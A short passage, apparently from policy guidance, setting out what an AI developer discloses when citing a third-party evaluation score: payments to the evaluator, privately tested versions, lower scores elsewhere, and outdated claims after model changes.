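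The developer should disclose any payment to the operator, including for other services, and how many versions it tested privately before choosing this one. If another operator gave the same version a much lower score, the developer should cite that score too. When the developer changes the model or its filters, it should remove the claim or label it out of date, because customers would otherwise assume that the score applies to the product they are buying.
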